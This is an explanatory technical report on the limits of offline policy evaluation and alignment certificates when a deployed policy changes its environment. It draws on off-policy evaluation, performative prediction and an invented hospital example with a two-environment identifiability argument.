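# Why offline checks cannot certify a policy that changes its environment

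## Offline checks and how a deployed policy changes its environment

An offline check tests a decision policy using only data from before the policy's deployment. A policy is a rule that chooses an action in each situation, such as which treatment to recommend for a patient, which advertisement to show a visitor, or when a car should brake. Organisations use offline checks because trying an unproven policy on real patients or in real traffic can do damage, and because they often already have plenty of records of past decisions. An analyst uses those records to estimate how well the new policy would have done, then compares the estimate with some standard.

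Offline checks use records of how patients, clinicians or drivers behaved under an older policy. If the new policy changes how these people or the systems around it behave, the analyst has measured an environment that no longer exists. Economists have worried about this problem for almost a century, and machine learning researchers began to study it under its own name in 2020.

### States, actions and logged data

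The theory of offline checks comes mostly from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how to act to collect reward. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) sets out the standard vocabulary. At each step the environment is in some state $s$, and the policy picks an action $a$ with probability $\pi(a|s)$. The action produces a reward $r(s,a)$, a number scoring the step, and the environment moves to a new state $s'$ with transition probability $T(s'|s,a)$. A Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of an environment, consists of the states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, together with a distribution over starting states and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Running a policy produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states, actions and rewards. The return of a trajectory is the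 discounted sum of its rewards, and the policy's expected return $J(\pi)$ is the average return over all the trajectories it could produce.

Levine and colleagues describe a medical case in which a policy takes a patient's symptoms and test results as inputs and chooses diagnostic tests and treatments. Clinicians would hesitate to use even a fully trained policy on patients, and nobody would let a half-trained one learn by trial and error on a ward. But hospitals do have treatment histories, in which physicians chose the actions. Such records of situations, actions and outcomes are called logged data. The rule behind the recorded actions, here the physicians' judgement, is the logging policy, written $\beta$. The policy under test is the candidate, written $\pi$. Offline reinforcement learning means learning a policy from a fixed set of such records without further contact with the environment.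 An offline check uses the same records only to judge an existing candidate, however it was produced.

### Estimating a candidate's return from old records

Averaging the returns in the logs gives the value of the logging policy. Off-policy evaluation is the attempt to get the value of $\pi$ out of them instead. Its basic tool is importance sampling, which gives more weight to records that the candidate would have been likely to produce. For $n$ logged trajectories with returns $R_1, \dots, R_n$, the estimate is

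$$\hat{J}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\prod_{t}\frac{\pi(a_t^i|s_t^i)}{\beta(a_t^i|s_t^i)}\right)R_i .$$

The product in brackets is the weight. Each factor is the candidate's probability of taking the recorded action at that step, divided by the logging policy's probability of taking it.

Take the smallest case, a single decision between two actions, A and B. The logging policy chose A 80% of the time, and the candidate would choose it 30% of the time. Suppose there are 100 records. In 80 of them the action was A, and 40 of those ended well (a return of 1, otherwise 0). In the other 20 it was B, and 14 ended well. The logging policy's own success rate is therefore 54%. An A record gets the weight 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and a B record gets 0.7/0.2 = 3.5, so the estimate for the candidate is

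$$\frac{40 \times 0.375 + 14 \times 3.5}{100} = 0.64 .$$

A direct calculation also gives 0.64, since A works 50% of the time, B works 70% of the time, and 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.64. The weights are a roundabout way to do this sum for one decision, but they become useful over many steps. The probability of a trajectory is the probability of its starting state multiplied, at every step, by the probability of the action and the probability of the next state. When the analyst divides the trajectory's probability under the candidate policy by its probability under the logging policy, the starting-state and transition probabilities cancel, leaving only the action probabilities. The analyst therefore needs no model of how patients respond to treatment, as long as the transition probabilities are the same under both policies.

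The method also needs coverage, meaning that the logs contain every situation and action that the candidate would produce. Had the logging policy never chosen B, all 100 records would be A records with a weight of 0.3, about half of them successes, and the estimate would come out near 0.15. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove that when returns lie between 0 and 1 this error goes in one direction only: missing coverage lowers the expected estimate. That is reassuring if the quantity is a benefit and the analyst wants a floor under it. For a rate of harm it is dangerous, since harms that the logs could not contain drop out of the sum and the policy looks safer than it is. (The cure is to score the absence of harm instead, so that whatever is missing from the logs counts against the candidate.)

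### From an estimate to a pass or a fail

An estimate by itself is a poor basis for a decision, because it may be high by luck. In the two-action case, two more successes among the 20 B records would have raised the estimate from 0.64 to 0.71. Over many steps the weights multiply, which makes the problem much worse. Thomas and colleagues generated 100,000 trajectories of 20 steps each for a simplified mountain-car problem, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley. Real returns lay between 0 and 1, but a single weighted return could in principle reach about 2.5 billion ($10^{9.4}$), and the largest observed was about 316.

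Thomas and colleagues wanted to use such data to compute a lower bound that the candidate's true expected return exceeds with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is an error probability that the user picks, such as 5%. Classical inequalities supply one, but it gets looser as the largest possible weighted return grows, even if no return that large appears in the data. On the mountain-car data, where the average weighted return was 0.191, the Chernoff-Hoeffding inequality gave a 95% lower bound of minus 5,831,000. That bound is correct but useless, because the return cannot fall below zero. They instead capped every weighted return at a threshold before averaging. Capping cannot raise the mean, so a lower bound on the capped mean is also a lower bound on the real one, and the range shrinks to the size of the cap. They chose the cap using one twentieth of the data and computed the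 bound on the rest. For the mountain-car data, this bound was 0.154.

A company can use such a bound to decide whether to deploy a policy. In their second experiment, they fitted a simulator to real data from a large company's website, and each policy chose between two classes of advertisement over 20 steps. The incumbent policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per trajectory and the candidate about 0.086. The 95% lower bound for the candidate was 0.077 with 2 million logged trajectories, barely above the incumbent, and 0.0803 with 5 million. If the company required only 95% confidence of some improvement, it could have approved the candidate at 2 million, but it would have had to keep logging if it wanted confidence that the improvement was worthwhile. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), a companion paper by the same three researchers, lets the user choose any performance floor and error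 probability, and its algorithm returns a policy below the floor with at most that probability.

Radi, Hanna and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning*, put the rule into a loop. They learn a policy from part of the logs, use the rest to compute a lower bound on its return, and deploy it only if the bound exceeds the logging policy's return. Otherwise, they collect more logs. They also estimate the logging policy's probabilities from the data instead of assuming they are known. They tested this on mountain car with 300 new trajectories per round, using 20 for learning and the rest for testing. Two of their three learning methods produced policies that came to outperform the logging policy. A variant of importance sampling never detected the improvement, but two estimators that use a fitted model of the environment did, by the fourth round for one of the learning methods.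 Radi and colleagues compute their bounds by bootstrapping, or repeatedly resampling the logs, and warn that the true error rate can then exceed $\delta$. The success of the model-based estimators also depends on the environment staying as it was under the logging policy, because their model is fitted to logs from that environment.

### What an alignment certificate can state

An alignment certificate is a statement, with a specified error probability, that a policy will meet a standard of human values after deployment. A lower bound on return can serve as one if it is high enough and the reward function captures what people care about, but any flaw in the reward function is also a flaw in the certificate.

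Another form rests on test questions. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, propose something like a driving test for machines. They represent human values as a reward function $R$ and count a policy $\pi'$ as ε-value aligned in an environment $E$ if, from every state, its expected return under $R$ falls short of the best achievable by at most $\varepsilon$:

$$V^*_R(s) - V^{\pi'}_R(s) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } s .$$

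The tester first sets how often a misaligned policy may pass and how often an aligned one may fail, then puts a small set of queries to the machine. How much the test can establish depends heavily on which queries are possible. A short test can establish exact alignment if the machine acts optimally for some reward function, that function uses the same features as the human's, and the tester can obtain either the function itself or the machine's preferences between pairs of trajectories. In one gridworld, where the human's reward is 50 for a green cell, minus 1 for a white one and minus 50 for a blue one, two preference questions are enough. If the tester can only ask a black-box policy for its action in given states, the test cannot establish alignment with certainty, because the policy may choose a different action in the same state next time.

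Policies are harder to test against real human preferences than against synthetic ones. In a simulated driving task, Brown and colleagues built tests from the preferences of a synthetic human. The best of these classified every policy correctly, one with only six questions. In a pilot study, a test built from real people's preference labels was 72% accurate.

The definition includes the environment $E$, so passing in $E$ does not generally guarantee passing elsewhere. In one exception, Brown and colleagues prove that two queries can establish ε-alignment across every environment with the same states and reward function, whatever its transition probabilities. The proof makes the demanding assumption that the tester can build arbitrary test environments and read the machine's entire optimal policy in each. More importantly, the theorem applies to a machine that acts optimally in whatever environment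 it is in, so it does not cover a policy that developers tuned to the old environment and then froze.

A certificate can also bound the rate of harmful behaviour, so that with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than a given fraction of cases will end in harm. Mathematically, this is still a bound on return, with a reward of 1 for each case that ends without harm and a minimum return set by the permitted harm rate. It deserves its own name because a limit on harm is much easier to state and defend in public than a total of discounted rewards.

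### Two kinds of shift

A candidate policy that acts differently from the logging policy will encounter states at different frequencies, even though the environment itself has not changed. For example, a physician who orders more scans sees more incidental findings, but the scans don't change which abnormalities patients have or how likely each one is to matter.

Even this shift in visited states can ruin a policy learned from logs. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a bound from earlier work on imitation. If a policy trained on correct action labels has an error rate of $\varepsilon$ on the states in the logs, its expected number of mistakes over $H$ steps can still grow as $H^2\varepsilon$, because one mistake can lead to states unlike any in the logs, where more mistakes are likely. If the learner can run the policy and get correct labels for the states it reaches, the growth is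 only $H\varepsilon$. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, the expected number of mistakes is ten in the first case and 0.1 in the second, ignoring a constant factor. When the task is to evaluate a policy, however, reweighting corrects for the shift in visited states, provided there is coverage and enough data to control the variance caused by the weights.

A deployed policy can also change the transition probabilities or the rewards themselves. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) write $M(\pi)$ for the environment that results from deploying $\pi$, with rewards $r_\pi$ and transition probabilities $P_\pi$, and $V^{\pi}_{\pi'}$ for the expected return from running $\pi$ in $M(\pi')$. Importance sampling on logs from $\beta$ estimates $V^{\pi}_{\beta}$, the candidate's return in the environment produced by the logging policy. Certifying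 the candidate for deployment requires $V^{\pi}_{\pi}$. Work on offline reinforcement learning, as Mandal and colleagues remark, has mostly assumed a static environment, in which the two returns are equal.

One of their examples, with a single state and two actions $a$ and $b$, shows how the two values can differ. If a policy plays $a$ with probability $\theta$, the reward is $\tfrac12 - k\theta$ for $a$ and $\tfrac12 + k\theta$ for $b$, for some small positive $k$. Suppose, for illustration, that $k = 0.2$ and the logging policy chooses each action half the time. Action $a$ then yields 0.4, $b$ yields 0.6, and the logging policy averages 0.5. Based on the logs, a candidate that always plays $b$ appears to raise the average to 0.6. Both actions are common in the logs, so coverage is perfect, and more records would only make the same estimate more precise. But after deployment $\theta$ is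 zero, so $b$ yields 0.5, the same as the logging policy's average.

Practitioners tend to call all of this "distribution shift", though the term covers problems that need different treatment. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, separate shifts with outside causes, such as an ageing population, from shifts that deployment causes. Only the latter are environment responses. They also distinguish covariate shift, in which the mix of cases changes but the relation between features and outcomes holds, from concept shift, in which that relation changes. Reweighting cannot fix every covariate shift. In one of their examples, a triage system may change which patients come to the hospital. Symptoms still point to the same illnesses, but the policy has changed who arrives, and weights made up of action probabilities do not correct for that. Mandal and colleagues hold the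 starting distribution fixed, but for a hospital it should probably be part of $M(\pi)$ too.

### Where the idea came from

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the idea that predictions can change what they predict to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would invalidate itself by changing the activity it described. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and Herbert Simon in separate work, replied that some forecast will still come true after publication if the outcome depends continuously on the published forecast. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that accurate prediction is always possible, however predictions influence the data, but that the accurate predictions are often undesirable.

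Robert Lucas's 1976 objection to how economists predicted the effects of policy is the one closest to the problem with offline checks. Economists at the time estimated statistical relations from past data and used them to predict the effects of new government policies. Lucas pointed out that those relations reflect choices people make with policy in mind, so a new policy will change the relations too. The standard example is the Phillips curve, a past association between inflation and unemployment that economists mistook for a trade-off governments could exploit.

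Perdomo and colleagues introduced the problem to machine learning in 2020 as "performative prediction", and later papers use "performative effects" for what this report calls environment responses. In their framework, deploying a model with parameters $\theta$ produces a data distribution $D(\theta)$, and the model is judged by its average error on that distribution. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split this error into the new model's error on the current distribution, which can be estimated from existing data, and the change in its error when the distribution shifts to $D(\theta)$. The environment's sensitivity is how far the distribution can move for a given change in the model. At zero sensitivity, the second part is zero and the ordinary theory applies. The notation $M(\pi)$ extends this idea to sequences of decisions, where a response can also change which states follow which actions.

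### Users, operators and the surrounding system

A deployed policy can change its environment through the system's users, its operators, or the physical and institutional arrangements around it. Recommender systems are the standard example of change through users. Mandal and colleagues point to repeated observations that these systems change both who uses a platform and how people behave on it. Users can also respond deliberately. Fybish and Susnjak imagine a patient who exaggerates his symptoms at the discharge interview to get the extra follow-up care given to "high-risk" patients.

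Operators are the people who work with the policy's output, such as clinicians. When a model predicts that a patient will probably die, the clinical team may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies as predicted. A high-risk prediction from a hospital readmission model can have the reverse effect by prompting follow-up care that keeps the patient out of hospital. In both cases, which Fybish and Susnjak use throughout their survey, the later records reflect the staff's reaction as much as the patient's illness. Operators also check and override a policy's output, and studies of deployed systems have measured changes in how carefully they check after a new policy arrives.

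A deployed policy can also change the surrounding system. When a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, it sends drivers there and the road becomes congested. A bank that charges higher rates to applicants with bad risk scores makes their loans harder to repay, and may cause the defaults that the scores predicted. Mandal and colleagues add the example of a self-driving car, which may change how pedestrians and other cars move, producing traffic that its designers did not plan for. The three channels overlap, since drivers are also users of the traffic service, and a single deployment can act through all three at once.

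### A hospital example

The following case is invented, figures included. A hospital wants to adopt a policy that advises clinicians on treatment. The state is the patient's record, the action is a recommended treatment, and a clinician reviews each recommendation before anything happens to the patient. The logs come from a period in which the same clinicians reviewed the recommendations of an older advice tool, which is the logging policy $\beta$. From these logs the hospital's analysts conclude that the new policy would give wrong advice in 2% of cases, and that clinicians catch 90% of wrong advice in time. Counting every uncaught error as a harm, they predict

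$$\text{harm rate} = 0.02 \times (1 - 0.90) = 0.002 ,$$

or 0.2%, against a limit that the hospital has set at 0.5%. Out of 10,000 patients, 200 would be the subject of wrong advice, clinicians would stop 180 of the errors, and 20 patients would come to harm where the limit allows 50. Suppose also that the logs are so large that sampling error hardly matters, and that they include every kind of case and recommendation the new policy would produce. Any sensible upper bound on the predicted harm rate then sits well under 0.5%, and the hospital issues its certificate.

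The 2% describes the new policy and the cases it meets, while the 90% describes the clinicians. The analysts measured the 90% in $M(\beta)$, when the old tool was giving the advice. The certificate requires the corresponding figure for $M(\pi)$, which nobody has observed yet, so it can fail even though the analysts' arithmetic is correct.

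## The formal argument that logged data are not enough

Suppose the clinicians come to trust the hospital's new policy and read its recommendations less carefully than they read the old tool's. They now catch 60% of wrong advice instead of 90%, and

$$\text{harm rate} = 0.02 \times (1 - 0.60) = 0.008 .$$

Of 10,000 patients, 80 come to harm. The analysts predicted 20, and the limit is 50. The records from before deployment would look the same if the clinicians had stayed as careful as they were before.

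### Two environments with the same logs

Suppose the description of a hospital includes $M$, the rule that turns a deployed policy into an environment, and that two hospitals differ only in this rule. In the benign hospital, with rule $M_0$, clinicians catch 90% of wrong advice under either policy. In the harmful one, with rule $M_1$, they catch 90% under $\beta$ and 60% under $\pi$. The two hospitals are identical while the old tool, $\beta$, stays in use, so $M_0(\beta) = M_1(\beta)$.

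The probability of a logged trajectory is

$$\rho(s_0)\prod_t \beta(a_t|s_t)\,T_\beta(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t) ,$$

where $\rho(s_0)$ is the probability of the starting state and $T_\beta$ stands for the transition probabilities in $M(\beta)$. Every factor describes either the old tool or the hospital under the old tool. Each possible log, of any length, therefore has exactly the same probability in both hospitals.

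An offline check takes the log, and perhaps the candidate's source code and some random numbers, and returns a pass or a fail. The candidate is the same in both hospitals, and the random numbers don't depend on the hospital. Since the inputs have the same distribution in both places, so do the results. A check that passes $\pi$ 99% of the time in the benign hospital also passes it 99% of the time in the harmful one.

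Suppose the hospital wants a certificate with an error probability of 5%, whichever kind of hospital it is. The check may then pass $\pi$ at most 5% of the time in the harmful hospital. Because the logs have the same distribution in both hospitals, it also passes $\pi$ at most 5% of the time in the benign hospital, where the policy is safe, so the check is nearly useless. A log ten times as long does not help, because the longer logs also have the same distribution in both hospitals. The argument holds for any method of analysis and any amount of computing power, so it applies to a neural network trained on the records as much as to an importance-sampling bound.

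*Post-Audit Mirage* (Behera and Payal, 2026) states the result for checks that may also abstain. Suppose a check deploys the policy with probability $p$, holds it back with probability $q$ and abstains with probability $r$, and that these probabilities are the same in both worlds. Deploying is wrong in the harmful world and holding back is wrong in the safe world, so the two error rates are $p$ and $q$. They add up to $1-r$, so the larger is at least $(1-r)/2$. A check that abstains 20% of the time must have an error rate of at least 40% in one of the worlds. Keeping both error rates to 5% or less requires abstaining at least 90% of the time.

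The argument applies a standard idea in statistics, that a quantity is identifiable only if unlimited data of the available kind would determine it, and Behera and Payal do not present it as a new principle. Earlier work on offline reinforcement learning used similar constructions. *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (2020) contains a pair of decision problems whose records are so alike that the number of samples needed to tell them apart grows exponentially with the number of steps. A large enough log would distinguish that pair, but no log made under $\beta$ can distinguish the two hospitals, because their records have exactly the same distribution.

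To demonstrate the theorem, Behera and Payal simulated 272 pairs of deployments, one safe and one harmful in each pair, with 50 rounds of updates. All 13,600 audit records matched byte for byte within their pairs. Given the same random numbers, nine offline decision rules made the same decisions for both members of every pair. The theorem guarantees this outcome, so the experiment mainly confirms that no information about the later harm leaked into the records.

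Another illustration involves the surrounding system instead of human attention. A hospital tests a rule that gives on-call clinicians a temporary token for exporting records, and the audit finds no immediate violations. In the safe world, every token expires before the next shift. In the harmful world, a separate program keeps some tokens active, and a later routing change sends more records from a small group of patients through sessions that use those tokens. An auditor could have told these worlds apart before deployment by asking for the program's configuration, but could not have looked up how clinicians will react to a tool they have not used yet.

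### The size of the error

Let $V(\pi; M)$ be the expected return of $\pi$ in environment $M$. The error that the environment's response adds to an offline estimate is

$$V(\pi; M(\pi)) - V(\pi; M(\beta)) .$$

An actual estimate $\hat{J}(\pi)$ also contains sampling error, and the two add up:

$$V(\pi; M(\pi)) - \hat{J}(\pi) = \big[V(\pi; M(\pi)) - V(\pi; M(\beta))\big] + \big[V(\pi; M(\beta)) - \hat{J}(\pi)\big] .$$

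Confidence bounds such as those of Thomas and colleagues control the sampling error, $V(\pi; M(\beta)) - \hat{J}(\pi)$, which shrinks as the log grows. The response error, $V(\pi; M(\pi)) - V(\pi; M(\beta))$, does not depend on the log's size. If the hospital scores 1 for each patient who avoids harm, then in the harmful case $V(\pi; M(\beta))$ is 0.998 and $V(\pi; M(\pi))$ is 0.992, so the response error is $-0.006$.

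Lucas made the same distinction. His objection was that a policy change alters the true structure of the economy, not that economists had estimated the earlier structure inaccurately.

According to *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (2025), conventional estimators calculate the value a policy would have had in the past, which is a sound forecast only when the environment is stationary. If the policy changes its environment, they do not correctly estimate even that past value. If the hospital had deployed $\pi$ a year earlier, its clinicians would have relaxed a year earlier, and the estimate leaves that out.

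The response error is easy to calculate in the one-state example from Mandal and colleagues, where action $a$ has reward $\tfrac12 - k\theta$, action $b$ has reward $\tfrac12 + k\theta$, and $\theta$ is the probability that the policy in use plays $a$. Suppose $k$ is still 0.2, but the logging policy plays $a$ only 1% of the time. The rewards are then 0.498 for $a$ and 0.502 for $b$. A million logged steps include about 10,000 uses of $a$, which is plenty for estimating its reward, and the analyst concludes that always playing $a$ would yield about 0.5 a step. Deploying that policy raises $\theta$ to 1 and lowers the reward for $a$ to 0.3, so the forecast is about 0.2 too high. In the benign twin of this environment, the rewards stay at 0.498 and 0.502 under every policy. The twin produces the same logs, but the analyst's forecast is correct there.

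For a logging policy with probability $\theta$ and a candidate with probability $\theta'$, the response error in this example works out as

$$k\,(1 - 2\theta')(\theta' - \theta) .$$

The response error grows with the strength of the response, $k$, and with the distance between the two policies, $\theta' - \theta$. It can have either sign because of the factor $1 - 2\theta'$. Going from playing $a$ 1% of the time to always playing it gives an error of $-0.198$. But the best policy in this environment, which plays $a$ a quarter of the time, has an offline estimate of 0.501 and earns 0.525, so the offline check is too pessimistic. Missing coverage is easier to guard against, because its error goes in only one direction and the analyst can choose the scoring so that this error is safe. Without knowledge of the response, no choice of scoring makes the response error safe.

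Organisations often want to know only whether a candidate beats their existing policy. The existing policy's return in its own environment is available from the logs, so the response error is entirely in the candidate's estimate. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Gets Worse*, isolate the same term and work out when it changes which candidate is chosen. If a check estimates every candidate's improvement to within $e$ of its improvement after deployment, it still selects the best candidate when that candidate leads the runner-up by more than $2e$. When the lead is smaller, the check may select a worse candidate, but that candidate's improvement is at most $2e$ below the best one's.

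In the one-state example, offline evaluation selects the wrong policy. With a logging policy that plays each action half the time, always playing $b$ has an estimated value of 0.6 but earns 0.5, as before. Playing $a$ a quarter of the time has an estimated value of 0.55 but earns 0.525. The response errors, $-0.1$ and $-0.025$, differ by enough to reverse the first policy's lead of 0.05. To use the rule in advance, the analyst would need to know $e$, which includes the size of a response that nobody has yet observed.

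Even a check with a low average error can favour the worse policy. Wang and colleagues imagine a family of policies with values evenly spaced between 0 and 1, and a check that scores them all correctly except for two neighbours, whose scores it swaps. For 100 policies, the average error is about 0.0002. If developers keep proposing to replace the better neighbour with the worse one, every proposal passes the check and lowers performance.

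### When predictions change outcomes

The two-environment argument establishes that a large error is possible. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, study a narrower case in which they can show that an error is certain. A person has features $X$, a deployed model $f$ turns them into a prediction $f(X)$, and the prediction influences the outcome $Y$. Their running example is the lender whose interest rates help to cause the defaults it predicts. They assume

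$$Y = g_1(X) + \alpha f(X) + \text{noise},$$

where $g_1(X)$ is the part of the outcome that depends on the person alone, $\alpha > 0$ is the strength of the response, and the noise averages zero. The features do not respond to the model.

An analyst collects data while a model $f_\theta$ is in use and finds $h^*$, the best possible predictor of $Y$ from $X$ on those data. The lender then replaces $f_\theta$ with another model, $f_\phi$. The extrapolation loss $\Delta R$ is the amount by which the average loss of $h^*$ rises as a result. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that

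$$\frac{\mu}{2}\,\alpha^2 d^2 \;\le\; \Delta R \;\le\; \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\alpha^2 d^2 , \qquad d^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[(f_\theta(X) - f_\phi(X))^2\big] .$$

Here $d^2$ is the average squared difference between the two models' predictions across the population, and $\mu$ and $\gamma$ are the loss function's minimum and maximum curvature. For squared error both equal 2, so the two bounds are equal and $\Delta R = \alpha^2 d^2$. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the new model's predictions differ from the old one's by 0.2 for every applicant, the loss rises by 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01. The loss would rise by the same amount if $h^*$ missed the expected outcome by 0.1 for every applicant.

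The lower bound is a problem for an offline check because it is zero only if $\alpha$ is zero or the two models agree on everyone in the population. If the lender deploys $h^*$ itself, then $f_\phi = h^*$ and $\Delta R$ is the difference between the loss of $h^*$ on the old data and its loss once in use. That difference is zero only if $h^*$ makes the same predictions as the model it replaces. The upper bound would help someone who knew a ceiling on $\alpha$, and bounds from an assumed sensitivity build on this idea. But $\alpha$ cannot be determined from records of $X$ and $Y$ alone, because the best fit to them is the single function $g_1(X) + \alpha f_\theta(X)$, whose two parts cannot be separated using those records.

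Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that recording the predictions as well is generally not enough. Suppose that the true outcome is $x + 0.5\hat{y}$, where $\hat{y}$ is the prediction a person received, and that the old model predicted $\hat{y} = x$. Everybody in the data then has an outcome of $1.5x$, apart from noise. The formulas $x + 0.5\hat{y}$, $1.5x$ and $1.5\hat{y}$ all fit equally well, however many people there are. If a new model predicts zero for everyone, the formulas give $x$, $1.5x$ and zero respectively, and the analyst has no basis in the data for choosing among them.

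In the general form of this result, the old prediction is any deterministic function of the recorded features, and the outcome depends on the prediction. The analyst then cannot identify the effect of a prediction on the outcome without assuming further structure. People with the same recorded features always received the same prediction, so the analyst cannot compare their outcomes under different predictions. Many advice tools work this way, giving the same recommendation every time for the same patient record.

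Recording the predictions and training on them can even increase a learning algorithm's error. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues took income data from the US census, simulated outcomes with a known response to a linear model's predictions, and gave a learning algorithm 200,000 records. With the predictions as an input, the algorithm attributed the whole outcome to them, as in the formula $1.5\hat{y}$. It then made large errors under a new model, even when the response was weak. An algorithm that never saw the predictions had a smaller error, which grew with the strength of the response, $\alpha$. Adding random noise to the old model's predictions fixed the problem in the same simulation. Such noise is one of several conditions that make the response identifiable.

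### Adding the environment's condition to the state

A reinforcement learning researcher might object that the environment only seems to change because the analysts have left something out of the state. The clinicians' attentiveness is a fact about the hospital like any other. If the state includes it, the hospital operates by the same rules under every policy.

It is formally valid to enlarge the state to $(s, c)$, where $c$ is the clinicians' current catch rate. The transition probabilities then include how $c$ changes in response to the advice clinicians receive. The benign and the harmful hospital become two ordinary Markov decision processes, and importance sampling is valid in either if the logs cover the enlarged states that $\pi$ would produce. But the logs contain no patient with $c = 0.6$, even if they contain every kind of patient with $c = 0.9$. Enlarging the state therefore turns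 the changing environment into a coverage failure without adding any information about what happens after deployment.

Analysts also cannot learn from the logs how $c$ gets from 0.9 to 0.6. Clinicians probably adjust to months of advice, so the enlarged state has to include some summary of that history. If the old tool had a 90% chance of making each recommendation that $\pi$ would make, coverage would be excellent by the usual standard. Yet the chance that it made 1,000 such recommendations in a row would be about $10^{-46}$. In theory, analysts with data from an unlimited number of hospitals could study some where the old tool happened to behave like the new one for months, but a real hospital has only one history, recorded under the old tool.

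*Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that does a job each day by walking or running. Walking earns 8 and running earns 10, but running wears out the motors and cuts the next day's return for both by a small fraction. Suppose the cut is 5% and the logs come from a large fleet of new robots, each used for one day, half walking and half running. Both actions are common in the logs, and running clearly earns more. But a robot that runs every day earns 10, then 9.5, and by the sixth day about 7.7, which is less than an unworn robot earns by walking. Adding motor wear to the state makes the problem stationary, but the logs still contain no data on how worn robots perform, because every robot in them started its day with no wear.

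Chandak and colleagues consider the enlarged-state approach, treating all the environments in a sequence as one "mega" decision process. They point out that methods for learning from a single unbroken history usually rely on ergodicity, which implies that the process can always return to any state. That assumption can fail when the environment changes. For example, public health evolves in response to past treatments, and nobody can return to an earlier year to try a different treatment. Chandak and colleagues instead assume that the way the environment changes stays fixed from one episode to the next. Their method needs this assumption to estimate the response, but the logs alone do not guarantee that it holds.

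More data on familiar states does not make up for missing data on others. *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* (2025) considers a learner that has unlimited data on the states a good policy visits in the long run, but none on how to get back to them after straying. It proves that no algorithm can then be guaranteed to find a policy within one half of the best average reward. This result concerns learning a policy, whereas the hospital only wants to evaluate one. But the hospital has worse data, since its log lacks the states where $\pi$ would spend most of its time.

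Enlarging the state has some value because it forces the analysts to name what might change. If the hospital has measured $c$ under several tools, they can also check how much it changed. If nobody recorded $c$, the analysts cannot even detect the coverage failure, because all the patients and recommendations they observe resemble those already in the logs.

### Assumptions that logging can secure

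Every inference from data needs assumptions, so a sceptic could fairly ask why this one deserves special treatment. Off-policy evaluation already assumes coverage, and an analyst who evaluates last year's policy for use next year assumes that no epidemic will arrive in between. Chandak and colleagues concede that if an environment can change arbitrarily, useful prediction may be impossible even when the changes are unrelated to the policy. If the two-environment argument rules out certificates, perhaps it also rules out forecasting.

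However, the organisation can often ensure coverage. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) studies how a company should choose actions when collecting data to evaluate another policy later. If the company knows neither the later policy nor the rewards, choosing every action equally often minimises the worst-case error. Coverage then holds because every action has a known, positive probability.

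This requires a larger sample. In one of their simulations, with 10,000 possible actions, they evaluated a policy that chose among the ten best. A logging policy that concentrated on ten promising actions gave as accurate an estimate with 1,000 records as uniform choice gave with 100,000. Either way, the company can collect the records before it deploys anything. Throughout, the distributions of users and of their reactions stay fixed. Douglas and colleagues write that the designer controls the sampling of actions "but not why and how users respond to ...".

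Randomising individual actions does not show how the environment will respond to a whole policy. A traffic service might send a random 1% of drivers down a side road and find that they save ten minutes. The logs would cover the side road thoroughly, but a policy that sent everybody there would block it. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues make the same distinction for predictions. When one person's prediction can affect other people's outcomes, changing it for that person alone has a different effect from deploying a new model for everyone. Clinicians' vigilance may work in a similar way. A few recommendations from the new policy $\pi$, scattered at random among the old tool's, would probably not change their habits. The hospital needs to know what those habits would be when most of the advice comes from $\pi$, and to find out it would have to deploy $\pi$ at least in part.

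Collecting more of the same data does not help either. *Provably Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Data Sources* (2023) studies a learner that has logs from several environments, each a randomly perturbed version of the target environment. The learner needs both enough records and enough environments. With too few environments, it cannot learn the target efficiently, even from infinitely many records of each. A hospital that has only used one advice tool has logs from one environment. Its problem is also harder, because a change in clinicians' habits would be a systematic effect of the new policy, whereas random perturbations may average out.

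Deploying $\pi$ also differs from an outside change such as an epidemic in what the logs can show. A few years of records include ordinary changes in patient mix, staffing and season, which give analysts some evidence of how fast conditions tend to change, though they can't rule out a surprise. The same records contain no deployment of $\pi$. The hospital also chooses when to deploy, so the untested condition begins exactly when people start to rely on the certificate.

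The hospital could still issue a certificate that rests on an assumption about how clinicians respond. It could certify that harm will stay below 0.5% if clinicians keep catching at least 75% of wrong advice, since 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005. That would be honest and far more useful than a pass with no stated condition. However, the 5% error probability would cover only the calculation from the logs, not the chance that the catch rate falls below 75%. The hospital would need other evidence about that.

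### What the argument leaves open

The argument requires only one harmful environment that is compatible with the logs. It does not show that clinicians will relax, or that any particular response will be large or harmful. The benign environment is equally compatible with the logs, and so is a third, in which clinicians distrust an unfamiliar tool, check it more closely, and catch 95% of its errors, bringing the harm rate down to 0.1%. Behera and Payal offer their export-token story as a plausible case, without evidence that it has happened, and they do not estimate how often deployed systems fall into such pairs.

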